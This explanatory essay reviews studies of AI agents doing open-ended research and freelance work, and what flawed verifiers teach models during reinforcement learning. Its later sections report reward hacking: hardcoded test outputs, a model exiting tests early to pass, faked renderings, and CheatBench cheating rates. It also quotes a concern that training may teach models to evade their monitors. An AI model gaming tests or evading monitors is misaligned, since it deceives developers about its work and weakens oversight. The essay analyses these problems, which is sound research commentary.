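In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Hong found that none of six models met the standard for employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results, so benchmarks are evidently an incomplete guide to this kind of work. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is direct evidence of poor judgement.

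Besides lacking a checker, however, Epoch's tasks differ from competition mathematics in requiring a model to gather context, use many tools and learn a house style from examples. These demands might cause even a talented new employee to fail some of the tasks. Models are also getting closer to meeting the standard. Hong and colleagues dropped one chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt.

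Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, think agents have made more progress on research tasks with easily verified results than on open-ended research. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, describes a test based on two unpublished papers. Agents received each paper's main research question, six days and a generous budget. The original researchers then reviewed what the agents wrote. The agents used Claude Opus 4.8, and their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*.

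The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but soon dropped them on the basis of poor or artificial data. They abandoned their most ambitious goals within a day, never fundamentally changed course after that, and used less than half of their budget for model calls. When they reviewed their own work, they raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. They never recommended accepting their own drafts in dozens of rounds of review, but they responded to the problems they found mainly by adding caveats.

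This complicates the idea that the agents lacked only a verifier's judgement. They could roughly recognise a weak paper but could not use that verdict to produce a better one. The probes of smaller models suggested something similar, since those models had internal signals of correctness but used them poorly. Still, the test covers only two papers, and the reviewers, who knew that AI had written both, may have preferred their own approach. Anthropic has also released several stronger models since Opus 4.8.

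A checkable result doesn't guarantee success in research either. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which agents had to invent a better way to train a language model. The researchers compared the agents' results with a method that trains a model to learn from its earlier mistakes, taken from a recent paper the agents had not seen. The agents' best efforts achieved 15% of that method's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computation. The agents could measure whether an idea worked, so the difficulty must have been something else, probably thinking of a good idea or choosing what to try next. But the test used only one method for comparison, so we can't tell how typical the 15% figure is.

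Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* reports on a much larger experiment, in which 936 AI agents each led a study over 12 weeks. The agents' papers scored higher for rigour than recent papers by people, but lower for novelty. About 89% of the human papers introduced a new method, concept or problem setting, compared with 20% of the agents' papers. The rigour scores are open to some doubt because language models produced at least some of them by reading the text. In the same experiment, AI reviewers who read only the text missed flaws that running the code revealed, so an outside check still added something to the models' judgement in research.

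The strongest evidence of progress on work without an automatic checker comes from freelance projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the Remote Labor Index, which covers projects in fields such as architecture, animation and web design. Human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's. In October 2025, the best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. Because people judged the results, the improvement can't be confined to tasks with automatic graders. But a project can contain many parts a program could check, such as whether a website loads, and the index doesn't show which kind of training produced the gains.

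### What a flawed verifier teaches

Even where a verifier exists, its verdict may be wrong. If a programming task tests a function on three inputs that the model can see, a program that merely lists the three expected outputs passes just as one that computes them does. Suppose two of eight attempts solve the task properly, two use such a list, and the other four fail. DeepSeek's algorithm gives all four passing attempts a score of +1.00. The update then makes both kinds of program more likely, and lists may become common faster because they are easier to write.

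In 2025, OpenAI documented a similar case from the training of one of its reasoning models on programming tasks. A flaw in the test software let a program end early and still pass, and the model learned to write programs that did this instead of solving the task. If RLVR compiles a verifier into a model, it compiles the program that gave the rewards, including its flaws, rather than the standard the developers intended.

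The problem is worse for tasks without exact answers, because a learned judge is easier to exploit than an exact check. Yang and colleagues add that a judge and a model trained together may adapt to each other, raising scores without improving the work by any outside standard.

IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* likewise links RLVR to shortcuts such as finding a hidden answer key. An agent on a freelance project might, for example, use an image generator to fake a 3D rendering. The article also reports cheating rates of 78% for Grok, 75% for Gemini and 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 on CheatBench, the Center for AI Safety's test of how often models take such shortcuts. Developers now use reinforcement learning on all the major models, so the low rate for Opus 5.5 suggests that this training doesn't make frequent cheating inevitable. The results can't show how much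 of the cheating RLVR caused, because they don't compare models before and after it.

### Agents that act without supervision

Valmeekam and colleagues argue that a general reasoning system that confidently makes wrong plans is unfit for safety-critical work or for situations where mistakes can't be undone. They wrote this about o1, and current models plan far more reliably. But an agent may take many steps before anyone looks at its work, and even with a low error rate, a mistake becomes more likely as the task gets longer.

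If training only improves retrieval, the remaining errors should be concentrated in unfamiliar situations, where the agent would be least able to notice them, so it would still need an outside verifier however high its benchmark scores rose. If training does teach judgement, the agent could safely do more on its own, but its self-checks would tend to miss the faults that the verifier missed in training. A second verifier of the same design would miss them too. Mantas Mazeika of the Center for AI Safety, quoted by IT Brew, says that training may inadvertently teach models to evade their monitors, in which case even a separate monitor might not detect the problem.

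The two views also imply different readings of the evidence about self-improving AI. Owen and Bye note that many people, including some at the leading companies, think such systems could be extremely dangerous. AI as Normal Technology points out that forecasts of explosive progress depend on agents automating AI research, and that most tests of this ability use narrow tasks with verifiable results. High scores on those tests make full automation look nearer than it is if training helps only with work close to what verifiers can check, but they are an early warning of it if judgement carries over to other work.

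Open-ended tests can help show which is the case, but they are slow. Kapoor, Narayanan and their colleagues spent more than a hundred hours analysing the agents' logs from the test with two papers, and a developer would have to repeat that work for each new model.
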